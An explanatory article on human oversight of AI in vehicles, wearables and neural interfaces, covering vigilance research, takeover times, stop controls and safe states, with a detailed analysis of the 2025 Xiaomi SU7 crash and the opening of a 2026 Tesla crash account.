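# Human oversight of AI in vehicles, wearables and neural interfaces

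## What human oversight of a device on or around the body involves

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can follow what the system is doing and can change or stop it when it goes wrong. People usually picture someone checking text, code or a recommendation, but AI also runs in machines that people ride in, wear or have implanted: cars that steer themselves, pumps that dose insulin, implants that send current into the brain, powered braces that move a leg, and glasses that alter what the wearer sees. Their outputs are movements, doses, pulses and images, which affect a body immediately.

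Human oversight of a device on or around the body mostly means interrupting actions already under way, because nobody can approve them one by one. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in the second its driver takes to work out what it is doing, and a pump halfway through a dose has already given the patient half of it. A chat assistant's answer, by contrast, can stay on the screen until someone has read it, and a proposed code change can wait a day for a colleague to approve it. Some people therefore argue that devices on or around the body need a stop control within the user's reach and stricter safety standards than chat or coding assistants.

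Having time to review does not guarantee a good review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw an AI agent's work, and some tasks contained a silent defect, a mistake without any visible error. Participants were not rushed, but they did not resolve most of these defects. They resolved 12 of 24 when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The counts are small, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive.

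### Where the person stands

A control loop measures something, acts on it and measures again, as a heating thermostat does. A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person acts or approves, as with a pump that proposes a dose and waits for a button press. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while that person watches and can step in, like the driver of a car that keeps its own lane. People are out of the loop when the system acts and no human action plays any part.

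These labels describe the role the design gives a person, but people don't always keep to it. The driver of the lane-keeping car is supposed to be on the loop, but is out of it once they start reading messages. Psychologists call the consequence the out-of-the-loop performance problem. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, people who go from actively controlling a system to passively supervising it get worse at predicting what it will do and at taking in new information. When the system fails, they may not understand why or know what to do.

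Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, points out that the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI already treat human intervention in every decision cycle as sometimes neither possible nor desirable. He adds that users who had to correct a system repeatedly would do better to replace or reconfigure it.

A person's role in a control loop is separate from how much say the person has. A loop needs a sensor that measures, a controller that compares the measurement with a target and gives a command, and a process that the command changes. In a heated house, these are the thermometer, the thermostat and the air in the room. A person can fill any of these roles. A driver turning a steering wheel is a controller. A patient who tells the clinic that her tremor has come back since the last change of settings is a sensor,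 supplying a measurement that the implant may be unable to take. The body that receives insulin, or the leg that a brace swings forward, is the process.

One person can be the sensor, the controller and the process. Someone with an insulin pump enters the carbohydrates in a meal and notices feeling shaky (sensor), confirms or cancels a dose (controller), and has the blood sugar that the dose lowers (process). These roles are not independent, which weakens the apparent advantage of giving oversight to the person closest to the body. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which clouds thinking, so the fault impairs the person who was supposed to notice it and cancel the dose. A driver whose car swerves without warning can still think clearly when the emergency begins, but a stop button does little for a user whose judgement or consciousness the device has already impaired.

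### The time condition

A device that depends on a person for its safety has to satisfy an inequality:

detection time + warning delay + human reaction and decision time + time to reach a safe state < time to harm

Everything in it runs on one clock, which starts when the problem first leaves a usable sign. A smoke alarm at night shows what each term means:

- Detection time is how long the smoke takes to drift from the kitchen to the detector on the landing and set it off.
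- The warning delay is the few seconds for which the circuit waits before it sounds, so that burnt toast does not wake the house.
- Human reaction and decision time runs from the first beep until the sleeper has woken, recognised the noise and decided to leave.
- The time to reach a safe state is the walk downstairs to the street.
- The time to harm is how long the staircase stays passable.

In a hypothetical escape from a house, four steps take 40, 10, 30 and 40 seconds, the last of them on the stairs. The total is 120 seconds, so the household gets out if the staircase stays passable for 150. A grandparent who needs 90 seconds for the stairs takes 170 and does not escape, but a design tested only on the average occupant would still pass. Testing with slower users matters more than usual for medical devices. Many people wear them because of an illness that makes them slow, weak or drowsy,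 so the typical user may be slower than the average person.

The time budget is the time to harm minus the time needed to reach a safe state. Detection, warning and the person's response must all fit within it, or the intervention comes too late. Engineers can often recover some of this time with earlier detection or a quicker stop. The person's share is harder to shorten because it contains two quite different things.

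Simple reaction time, such as the time a person takes to press a button when an expected light appears, is a fraction of a second. Choosing among several responses takes longer, and each added option increases the delay by a smaller amount. Understanding a situation takes longer still. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and partial decisions about what would come next, which were more useful than the raw readings. An operator who has to act at once lacks this preparation and must rely on minimal information. In measurements, drivers take seconds to make their first deliberate movement after a request to take over, and that movement does not show that they understand the situation.

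Bainbridge drew practical rules from this that amount to an early version of the time condition. If the process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is enough. With less time, operators can sometimes gain a little by making responses automatic through frequent practice on a realistic simulator. If the response needs more separate actions than the time allows, the machine has to perform some of them. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that the plant should not be built.

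### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Bainbridge's larger argument implies that the human term in the inequality tends to grow as the machine gets better. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of difficult ones, including monitoring the automation. The automation is there because it does the job better than the operator, using more information and deciding faster than any person could follow. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that monitoring is a "very boring but very responsible" job for someone without the skill to take over.

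The evidence on boredom goes back to the Second World War. According to the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more blips the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a simulated radar display that resembled a clock face, with a single pointer that moved in small steps. Occasionally the pointer made a double jump, and the observer had to press a button. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half-hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after 30 minutes and continued to fall more gradually for the rest of the session.

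Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and later experiments have repeatedly confirmed it. The decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. In demanding tasks it can begin within a few minutes. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on this research, cites studies in which trained lifeguards, regardless of experience, became markedly worse at spotting drowning swimmers within 10 minutes of continuous watching.

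Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this work, report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A car maker that relies on telling drivers to pay attention at all times is therefore using a measure that failed in those experiments.

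Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Since the early 1960s they have used signal detection theory, which splits a watcher's performance into two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression made by a real signal and the average impression made by the background, divided by the spread of those impressions. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the watcher reports it. The watcher detects fewer signals if d′ shrinks, or if the criterion becomes stricter even though d′ stays the same. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Some researchers tried to explain the conflict by the pace of events, proposing that criterion shifts dominate when events come slowly and that losses of sensitivity show up more when they come fast.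 Klein and Feltmate think researchers should give more weight to a third possibility, that the watcher may stop attending for a while, by looking away or daydreaming. This is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two.

The reason a watcher misses signals affects how the device should be designed. A watcher who has grown reluctant to report doubtful signals might do better with a way of stepping in that causes little disruption when the alarm is false. One who has looked away needs a warning that doesn't depend on sight. *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives some support for using sound, since people keep watch more steadily by ear than by eye, and signals to both at once work better than signals to either alone.

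Some dispute how far the laboratory decrement applies outside the laboratory. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters produce it by imposing an artificial vigil on their subjects. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* answers that studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring find similar failures in realistic settings. Even if Hancock is right that the imposed vigil causes the decrement, a car that steers itself and requires its driver to watch imposes such a vigil on every drive.

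The size of the effect in driving is less certain than its existence. *Mind the road*, a simulator study that recorded drivers' brain activity, found no overall effect of time on how fast they responded to hazards, but response times rose slightly over the session under partial automation and stayed fairly stable under manual control.

Changes over repeated drives may matter more than changes within a single drive. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* measured people's trust before and after each of several drives with a partially automated system that worked reliably until the end of the last drive. Trust rose a little in the early sessions and then levelled off. When the system failed, 19 of the 22 participants intervened only after the car had passed a speed limit sign at more than the posted speed. For eight of those 19, the shortest time to collision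 (the time left before impact if nothing changed) fell below 1.5 seconds, which the study treats as critical. Most participants intervened late but still in time to avoid a collision, sometimes narrowly, and two hit the obstacle.

A failure makes people more alert, but not for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving experiment with 20 participants in the relevant analysis, trust dropped after the automation first failed. It was already rising again ten seconds after a second failure ended. Scrutiny faded in a similar way in *Looks Fine to Me*, but more slowly.

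Checking that the person is awake does not solve the problem either. Railways have long used dead-man pedals and buttons that the driver must press at intervals. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reviews early trials in which drivers learned to respond to these devices automatically, and kept responding correctly even after their vigilance and grasp of the situation had declined. Bainbridge had noticed the same thing about log-keeping in control rooms, where people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

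Bainbridge recommended using automatic alarms for monitoring, but asked who would notice when an alarm was not working. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, recalls the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where an indicator showed a valve as closed while it was stuck open. A closed-loop controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault also hides it, so the trend may become visible only when it can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

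Taking over from an automated system also requires skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills decay without use, starting with fine timing, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because memory depends on how often it is used. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the situation requires more skill than usual. Hallsworth gives the example of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, whose pilots stalled the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected and they suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude.

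Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. A driver who learned in a self-steering car, or a patient who has never worked out a dose without the pump, may similarly lack the skills to do the task unaided. Some three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

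### Local interruption and the safe state

If people monitor a device poorly, they need a good way to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the overseer is able to act from whether an intervention is available and workable at that moment. The overseer's ability to act depends on authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. Many systems have a responsible human but no workable intervention. The reverse can also happen, for example when a device has an excellent stop button but its user is asleep.

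Local interruption means stopping or overriding a device from where the user is, without a network or a remote worker, and in a way the AI software cannot block. A treadmill's safety key is a familiar example. The runner clips its cord to their clothes, and if they fall or pull the cord, the key comes out and the belt stops. This example illustrates four requirements for local interruption.

The user has to be able to reach the control in whatever position they are in when something goes wrong, which may be lying down, strapped in or holding a rail. Someone who is frightened and has not used it for a year has to be able to recognise it, by touch if necessary. It has to work when the connection has dropped and when the AI software has crashed or is causing the fault, so it cannot depend on that software to interpret and accept a stop command. Using the control has to bring the device to a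 safe state.

The safe state is the condition that a device should reach when someone stops it or when it develops a fault. Simply turning the device off is often unsafe. A car is usually safe when stopped out of traffic, but not when stopped in the fast lane. Bainbridge gave the example of an aircraft in flight, which the crew has to stabilise because they cannot shut it down. A powered brace that goes limp on the stairs drops its wearer. An insulin pump can stop for a few minutes without harm, but stopping can cause serious harm if nobody notices until morning, so a safe state can have a time limit. A device whose user cannot press anything also needs a fallback, which is what it does by itself when it cannot continue and no one responds.

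An emergency stop halts an automated process but does not let people adjust it. When stopping is disruptive and restarting is a nuisance, people tend to let the process run even when they doubt it. Herrmann describes a related problem with the brake assistant in heavy lorries. It may brake when it should not where cars merge from a slip road and cut in close, so some drivers switch it off there and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes intervenability as a design requirement: users should have an interface for changing an automated process temporarily, after which the automation resumes. In the lorry, this control would suspend the assistant for a preset time, switch it back on and signal that it had done so.

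Herrmann distinguishes several kinds of intervention. The three that matter most for physical devices are stopping, taking over and correcting, and a self-parking car can illustrate all of them. The driver stops the car when she halts the manoeuvre to let a group of small children pass. She takes over when she sees that the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree and parks it herself. She corrects the car when she leaves the parking to it but tells it, for this occasion, to change direction further from the tree. Herrmann adds that a brave driver could also stand in front of the tree so that the car's sensors treat her as an obstacle.

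Herrmann ranks these by mental effort. Stopping requires little more than deciding when to resume. Taking over draws partly on routine. Changing a threshold or a rule requires the user to foresee its effects. The ranking comes from a psychological theory of how people plan actions. Herrmann did not test the ranking, and he says that no complete interface of this kind exists yet. The ranking does fit the time condition well. A user with only seconds to act can stop a device or fall back on a well-practised takeover, and can leave adjusting thresholds until there is less time pressure.

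A person can correct a device faster by hand than through a menu. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a car that steered itself through repeated overtaking manoeuvres at 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the car gave no warning before following a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver acted. Under shared control, driver and automation both applied force to the steering wheel continuously, and the driver corrected the car by pushing against the automation. Under traded control, any push above a small threshold of 0.2 newton metres gave the driver full authority. Drivers who fought the wheel harder felt less understood by the car, and they reported that resistance to their steering weakened their sense of control. The researchers treat these results as preliminary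 because the participants were few and came from one university community. Still, the results suggest that people may not feel in control when a machine resists their corrections.

Herrmann would let a system end a temporary intervention by itself if the intervention was leading into danger. That is sensible for a lorry's brake assistant, but a stop that the software can lift does not meet the definition of local interruption. A device on the body probably needs both a control that lapses and one that holds until the user releases it, and the user has to be able to tell them apart. In the traded-control trials, the automation began to take back the steering once the driver's push had stayed below the threshold for more than a second. A driver who loosened their grip for that long to think gave up control without deciding to, so Herrmann wants the interface to show at every moment who is in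 control.

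## The Xiaomi crash of 2025 and the time drivers need to take over

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a motorway near Tongling, in Anhui province, eastern China, and caught fire. The crash killed the three university students in the car. For the previous 17 minutes the car had been steering itself with Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a feature that controls speed, changes lanes and takes slip roads on motorways. NOA is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout and step in whenever necessary. The driver stepped in about a second after the car warned her of an obstacle, but the car still hit the barrier at about 97 km/h.

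### The last seconds in Xiaomi's log

Xiaomi, a smartphone maker that had started selling cars the year before, published a timeline of the crash on 1 April. 孙 and 张 (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, set out the entries for a Chinese newspaper:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switched on, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to hold the steering wheel |
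| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over; wheel 22° to the left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1° to the right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the concrete barrier |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call starts |

The timeline gives times only to the second and places the impact within a two-second window, so the driver had roughly two to four seconds between the warning and the impact. Press accounts differ for the same reason. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, gives two seconds in one place and three in another, while TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, gives no more than three.

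Roadworks had closed the lane, and traffic had to cross to the opposite carriageway. The driver steered left, and the front passenger side of the car struck the barrier. An engineer told KrASIA that turning the wheel by 22 degrees at that speed could easily make the car skid. Hard braking typically takes about 60 per cent of the pedal's travel, roughly twice what the driver used at first.

All of this comes from Xiaomi, which chose the entries to publish. The published entries do not show when the cameras first picked up the barrier, where the driver was looking in the last minutes, or whether automatic emergency braking started. Xiaomi told reporters it had given its driving and system data to the police, according to TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data*. Shen, writing for the Chinese news site Jiemian, reported that the Tongling authorities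 had set up a special investigation team.

No official finding on the cause appears to be public, and one may never be, because road accident reports and forensic findings in China usually stay closed, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*. The official findings in that article are about another SU7, which crashed at 167 km/h in Chengdu in October 2025 and whose driver police suspected was drunk, so they don't show how NOA behaved in Tongling.

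### How far ahead the warning had to come

A car that has to stop for an obstacle covers some distance before the driver brakes and more while it is braking. If v is the speed, t the takeover time and a the deceleration, the total is

distance = v × t + v² / 2a

At 116 km/h, v is 32.2 metres per second. A common value of t is 2.72 seconds, an average from published studies. A reasonable value of a for hard braking on a dry road is 8 m/s². The car then travels 87.6 metres before the driver acts and another 64.8 metres while stopping, or about 152 metres in total. Covering that distance at 116 km/h takes 4.7 seconds, so the warning has to come at least that long before the car would reach the barrier at unchanged speed, whereas the driver in Tongling had two to four seconds.

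The calculation simplifies the crash in several ways. The SU7 had already begun to slow when it gave the warning, which would shorten the distance a little. Brakes take a moment to build up pressure, and a wet road lengthens the stop. Steering around an obstacle can take less room than stopping, if there is somewhere to go. The biggest difference is that the driver took over in about one second instead of 2.72 seconds.

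The log also allows a rough estimate of the distance to the barrier. If the car slowed evenly from 116 to 97 km/h, it covered about 59 metres in two seconds or 118 metres in four. Engineers who spoke to KrASIA gave a similar range of 60 to 130 metres. The table is based on full braking at 8 m/s² for both distances, with the car keeping its speed until braking starts.

| Full braking begins | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed, barrier 59 m away | Impact speed, barrier 118 m away |
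|---|---|---|---|
| At the warning | 65 m | 34 km/h | No impact |
| 1 second later | 97 m | 89 km/h | No impact |
| 2.72 seconds later | 152 m | 116 km/h | 84 km/h |

KrASIA concludes that both the driving system and the driver failed to detect and react to the obstacle in time. Whether that is fair to the driver depends largely on whether she had two or four seconds after the warning, which the log leaves unclear. If she had four, full braking would have stopped the car about 20 metres short of the barrier, and her light braking was a serious mistake. If she had two, she could have done little after the warning, since perfect braking after the same one-second takeover would have reduced the impact speed only from 97 to 89 km/h. She might still have seen the barrier before the car detected it, as a Level 2 driver is supposed to.

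Sensor range limits how early a warning can come. This SU7 was the standard version, which relied on cameras, one radar and ultrasonic sensors. It had no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and finds stationary objects earlier. An industry insider told KrASIA that systems of this type can detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a motorway, but become much less reliable beyond 60. According to the equation, the highest speed at which an average driver could still stop after a warning is about 86 km/h if the warning comes at 100 metres, and 58 km/h if it comes at 60. At 116 km/h, such a car can't give an average driver enough warning of a stationary obstacle, however well the warning is designed, so stopping in time depends on the driver seeing the obstacle first.

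Automatic braking needs far less distance because it doesn't wait for the driver to react. In the first row of the table, the car either stops or hits the barrier at 34 km/h. An expert in KrASIA similarly estimated that emergency braking that detected an object within 100 metres should be able to cut the speed to 30 or 40 km/h. Xiaomi said the SU7's emergency braking could act at up to 135 km/h for a vehicle ahead and up to 120 km/h for a stationary vehicle at night. According to TechNode, however, it did not respond to cones, barriers or guardrails, possibly to prevent false braking.

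A needless warning irritates the driver, while needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, so designers have a reason to let the car warn on weaker evidence than it needs for braking. But Bainbridge's rule was that the machine has to respond by itself to failures that develop within seconds, and a car travelling at 116 km/h with a barrier 60 metres ahead is such a case.

### How long drivers take

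Takeover times vary greatly around the figure of 2.72 seconds. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on what happens when an automated car hands control back to its driver. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10 per cent. By that measure, the Tongling driver had clearly taken over by 22:44:25.

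An earlier analysis that they cite covered 520 takeover cases from the literature. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 seconds in the fastest study to 19.79 in the slowest, and the average of the means was 2.72. Four vehicle manufacturers reported another 1,143 cases, which averaged only 1.14 seconds, with each manufacturer's mean between 0.83 and 3.10. One possible reason for the gap is that test drivers expect failures and watch for them, while study participants may be reading or watching a film.

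The average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. If nine drivers take 2 seconds each and the tenth takes 9.2, the average is 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues therefore warn against basing the time budget on the mean.

Liang and colleagues found 23 factors that affect takeover time. Drivers generally take longer when they are busy with something else, especially if it demands thought. They respond faster when the danger looks urgent. One study found that older drivers were slower, but another found no significant difference by age. Liang and colleagues do not think the studies allow a clean comparison of how much each factor matters, because the experiments vary several at once.

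It is hard to set a single takeover time, partly because drivers take longer to respond when the car gives them more time. When it gives them very little, they respond quickly but badly, often by overreacting. The Tongling driver took over very quickly, turned the wheel sharply and braked lightly, which fits that pattern, although one case can't confirm it.

Most of this research comes from driving simulators. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, and advise caution in applying simulator results to real cars. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies in which simulated takeovers typically last 3 to 8 seconds. Tests on real roads suggest that about 7 seconds of warning is enough in most situations and that 4 seconds is the minimum.

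Seven seconds is also the time budget that experimenters most often give distracted drivers, but some have found it too short for drivers to understand what is around them. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. When Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time, which averaged 2.65 seconds, from those recommendations, an average of 6.00 seconds remained for the driver to work out what to do and do it. At 116 km/h, a car travels nearly 280 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds, far more than the 152 metres in the stopping calculation, which assumed that the driver would brake fully and correctly the moment she took over.

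Giving drivers more time does not always help. They may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. In one study, a 7-second time budget was too long at 80 km/h but suited speeds between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes improve as the budget grows and then decline, forming an upside-down U. They based this curve on a qualitative reading of the literature and have not measured it. They expect the decline to be moderate, because safety stays high while comfort and efficiency suffer. Older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. If the curve is right, a carmaker unsure of the best budget should choose a longer one.

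The paper proposes an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need to take over in this situation and adds a buffer. This only works when the car detects the problem early enough to give the driver that much time.

### Warnings that come as the car leaves its lane

Level 2 cars sometimes give almost no warning that the driver needs to take over. Li and colleagues tested two, from different manufacturers, on a closed track in Chengdu by driving them into curves and towards stationary obstacles. Both had cameras and radar but no lidar. Neither car asked the driver to take over, so the researchers counted lane-departure warnings as takeover requests.

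On the curves, these warnings came 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before the car left its lane, less than the average takeover time for any of the four manufacturers in the review. Whenever a car gave the warning, it also switched off lane keeping immediately, so the driver lost that help just as they learned something was wrong.

Both cars ran wide at 120 km/h on a bend with a 250-metre radius, which requires a sideways acceleration of about 4.4 m/s², nearly half the pull of gravity. One car also left its lane under about half that acceleration, at 90 km/h on the same bend and at 120 km/h on a bend with a 500-metre radius. The other stayed in its lane in both cases. This difference is more worrying for ordinary driving than the failure they shared, because two cars with the same level of automation had quite different limits and a driver would have had no obvious way of knowing them.

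The obstacle tests resemble the Tongling crash more closely. At 60 km/h, one car recognised a stationary vehicle and stopped, while the other did not react. Neither recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. Both detected a pedestrian standing along the road and gave a warning, but neither slowed down, and the test driver had to intervene.

Li and colleagues based these tests on two real crashes from 2022 in which the cars gave no warning. In one, a car under NOA took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing. The system stopped steering 2.4 seconds before impact and switched off completely with 1.75 seconds left. The driver braked and steered with 0.75 seconds left, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. In the other, a car drove towards roadworks marked with cones, signs and construction vehicles, and the driver took over 1.49 seconds before the collision.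 A similar Level 2 system had therefore already failed to handle roadworks more than two years before the Tongling crash.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over safely when there is an obstacle ahead and 1.87 seconds when the car is drifting sideways. Both figures are less reliable than they look. The first is presented as a minimum but adds two averages, 2.72 seconds and the 1.40 seconds left before collision when the test drivers took over from cars that had missed an obstacle. Those drivers had been told to wait until 2 seconds or less remained, so the 1.40 partly reflects the instructions. The figure for drifting adds the same 1.40 seconds to 0.47 seconds, which measures how late one of the cars gave its warning rather than how much time a person needs. The drivers were also young, experienced and fully briefed, and the researchers describe their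 results as relatively short reference values.

### What changes at Level 3

At Level 2, the driver bears the consequences if a warning comes late. TechNode notes that the driver in Tongling could be held liable for the crash because Level 2 systems require her to stay attentive and ready to intervene. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away, so it has to allow for a driver who hasn't been watching the road.

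UN Regulation 157, the United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping systems, sets out how such a handover has to work. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The first version, which took effect in 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. The steps are as follows:

1. While it drives, the system keeps checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and able to respond. It needs at least two separate signs of this from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or use of the car's controls. Without them it gives a warning, and if the warning goes unanswered for 15 seconds it has to ask the driver to take over.
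2. The request to take over is called a transition demand. For an event that the system can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop by itself before reaching that point. For an unexpected event, which in the regulation includes roadworks, it has to come as soon as the system detects the problem.
3. The system goes on driving during the demand and may slow down. After 4 seconds at the latest it has to make the warning more intense, with something the driver can feel, such as vibration.
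4. If the driver takes the wheel, the system hands over control and switches off.
5. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, its fallback, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally in its own lane and with a deceleration of no more than about 4 m/s². After a severe fault it may start this manoeuvre immediately.

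The car stays in control during the 10 seconds it waits for the driver to take over, but it may reach a hazard sooner. At 116 km/h it covers 322 metres in that time and needs another 130 to stop at 4 m/s², or about 450 metres in total. No camera system like the SU7's has that range, so a full handover at motorway speed works mainly for limits identified in advance from a map or other information.

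If a danger appears closer than that and a collision is imminent, the regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre, in which the system brakes or evades as hard as necessary without waiting for the driver. A barrier detected at 100 metres would fall under this rule, and a car that immediately brakes at 8 m/s² can stop from 116 km/h within that distance. Regulation 157 would have made the system responsible for stopping for the barrier in Tongling, though it could not have made the barrier easier to detect.

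Few drivers have ever used such a system. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under the regulation in December 2021 and offered Drive Pilot in its S-Class and EQS saloons. BMW followed in 2024 with the 7 Series. In January 2026, news outlets reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, and it is unclear which Level 3 cars, if any, a private buyer could still order late that year. Every driver-assistance system on sale in China at the time of the Tongling crash was Level 2 or below, according to TechNode, although Huawei, GAC and Zeekr hoped to launch Level 3 features later in 2025.

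### China's response and the limits of driver monitoring

The Tongling crash led Chinese regulators to finalise stricter rules for driver assistance, as OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) reports. Xiaomi also recalled 116,887 SU7 cars in September 2025 because, according to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), the motorway assistant might not adequately recognise or respond to extreme situations, which raised the risk of a collision.

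Xiaomi corrected the fault with an over-the-air software update, so owners did not have to bring their cars in. An update can improve how a car interprets its sensors and when it warns or brakes, but it can't add a sensor. Xiaomi introduced new hardware in the revised SU7 of March 2026, which Caixin's *Xiaomi Revamps SU7 With Safety Upgrades After Fatal Crashes* (2026) describes as a response to public concern after two fatal crashes.

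The new mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires Level 2 systems to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, to warn them within set times, and to lock out drivers who stay disengaged. These measures target driver attention, so their relevance to the Tongling crash depends on how much inattention contributed to it.

The SU7 already monitored its driver to some extent. It gave an alert for mild distraction a minute after she switched NOA on, and a prompt to hold the wheel eight and a half minutes later. According to KrASIA, such a hands-off alert clears only when the driver grips the wheel firmly. The published log shows no other alert in the 7 minutes and 36 seconds before the obstacle warning. Either she was attentive by the car's measure during that time, or the car failed to detect that she wasn't. She took over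 faster than the average in the research, so stricter monitoring could have saved little time after the warning.

Monitoring the road could have helped before the warning. A driver who notices a closed lane 200 metres away hardly needs the car to detect it at 60. But drivers may have reasons to leave the monitoring to the car. The Tongling driver's mother recalled warning her daughter not to rely on the system, and her daughter answering that the technology was proven. Xiaomi's manual listed construction materials among the things its collision warning might miss, but an engineer told KrASIA that most drivers don't recall such lists on the road.

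How well monitoring keeps drivers attentive depends on what it measures, and hands on the wheel are a poor sign of readiness. Liang and colleagues cite research in which the time drivers took to get physically ready barely changed across situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. The time people need to understand the situation and act on it varies widely, and a steering wheel sensor does not measure it. Drivers could also learn to touch the wheel automatically when prompted, as train drivers learned to respond to their vigilance devices.

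Eye tracking is a more direct check on a driver's attention. Liang and colleagues list visual attention and physical readiness among the best-validated predictors of takeover time, and consider both reliable enough to use in cars now. But a camera can only detect where the eyes are pointing, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The evidence is also about how well monitoring predicts a slow takeover, so it is weaker support for the claim that monitoring prevents crashes.

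A lockout takes the automation away from drivers who have repeatedly failed to supervise it. It may also deter people who would otherwise treat the alerts as a nuisance. But it does nothing in the seconds before an impact, and it only responds to disengagement that the car detects, so a driver who satisfies the sensors without paying attention will never trigger one.

A driver who relies on warnings to pay attention has no realistic chance of responding when the warning comes half a second before the car leaves its lane, and better driver monitoring will not change that. The car has to detect the problem sooner, brake by itself or drive more slowly. Monitoring could help set the speed, since a car that detects its driver looking away could slow down until its sensor range gives that driver enough time to respond. With a range of 100 metres and an average takeover time, the stopping equation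 gives a speed of about 86 km/h, or about 60 km/h for a driver who needs 5 seconds to take over.

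## The Texas Tesla crash of 2026 and whose command should win

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's Level 2 system. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary page on the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that data from the car indicate the driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph (48 km/h) zone.

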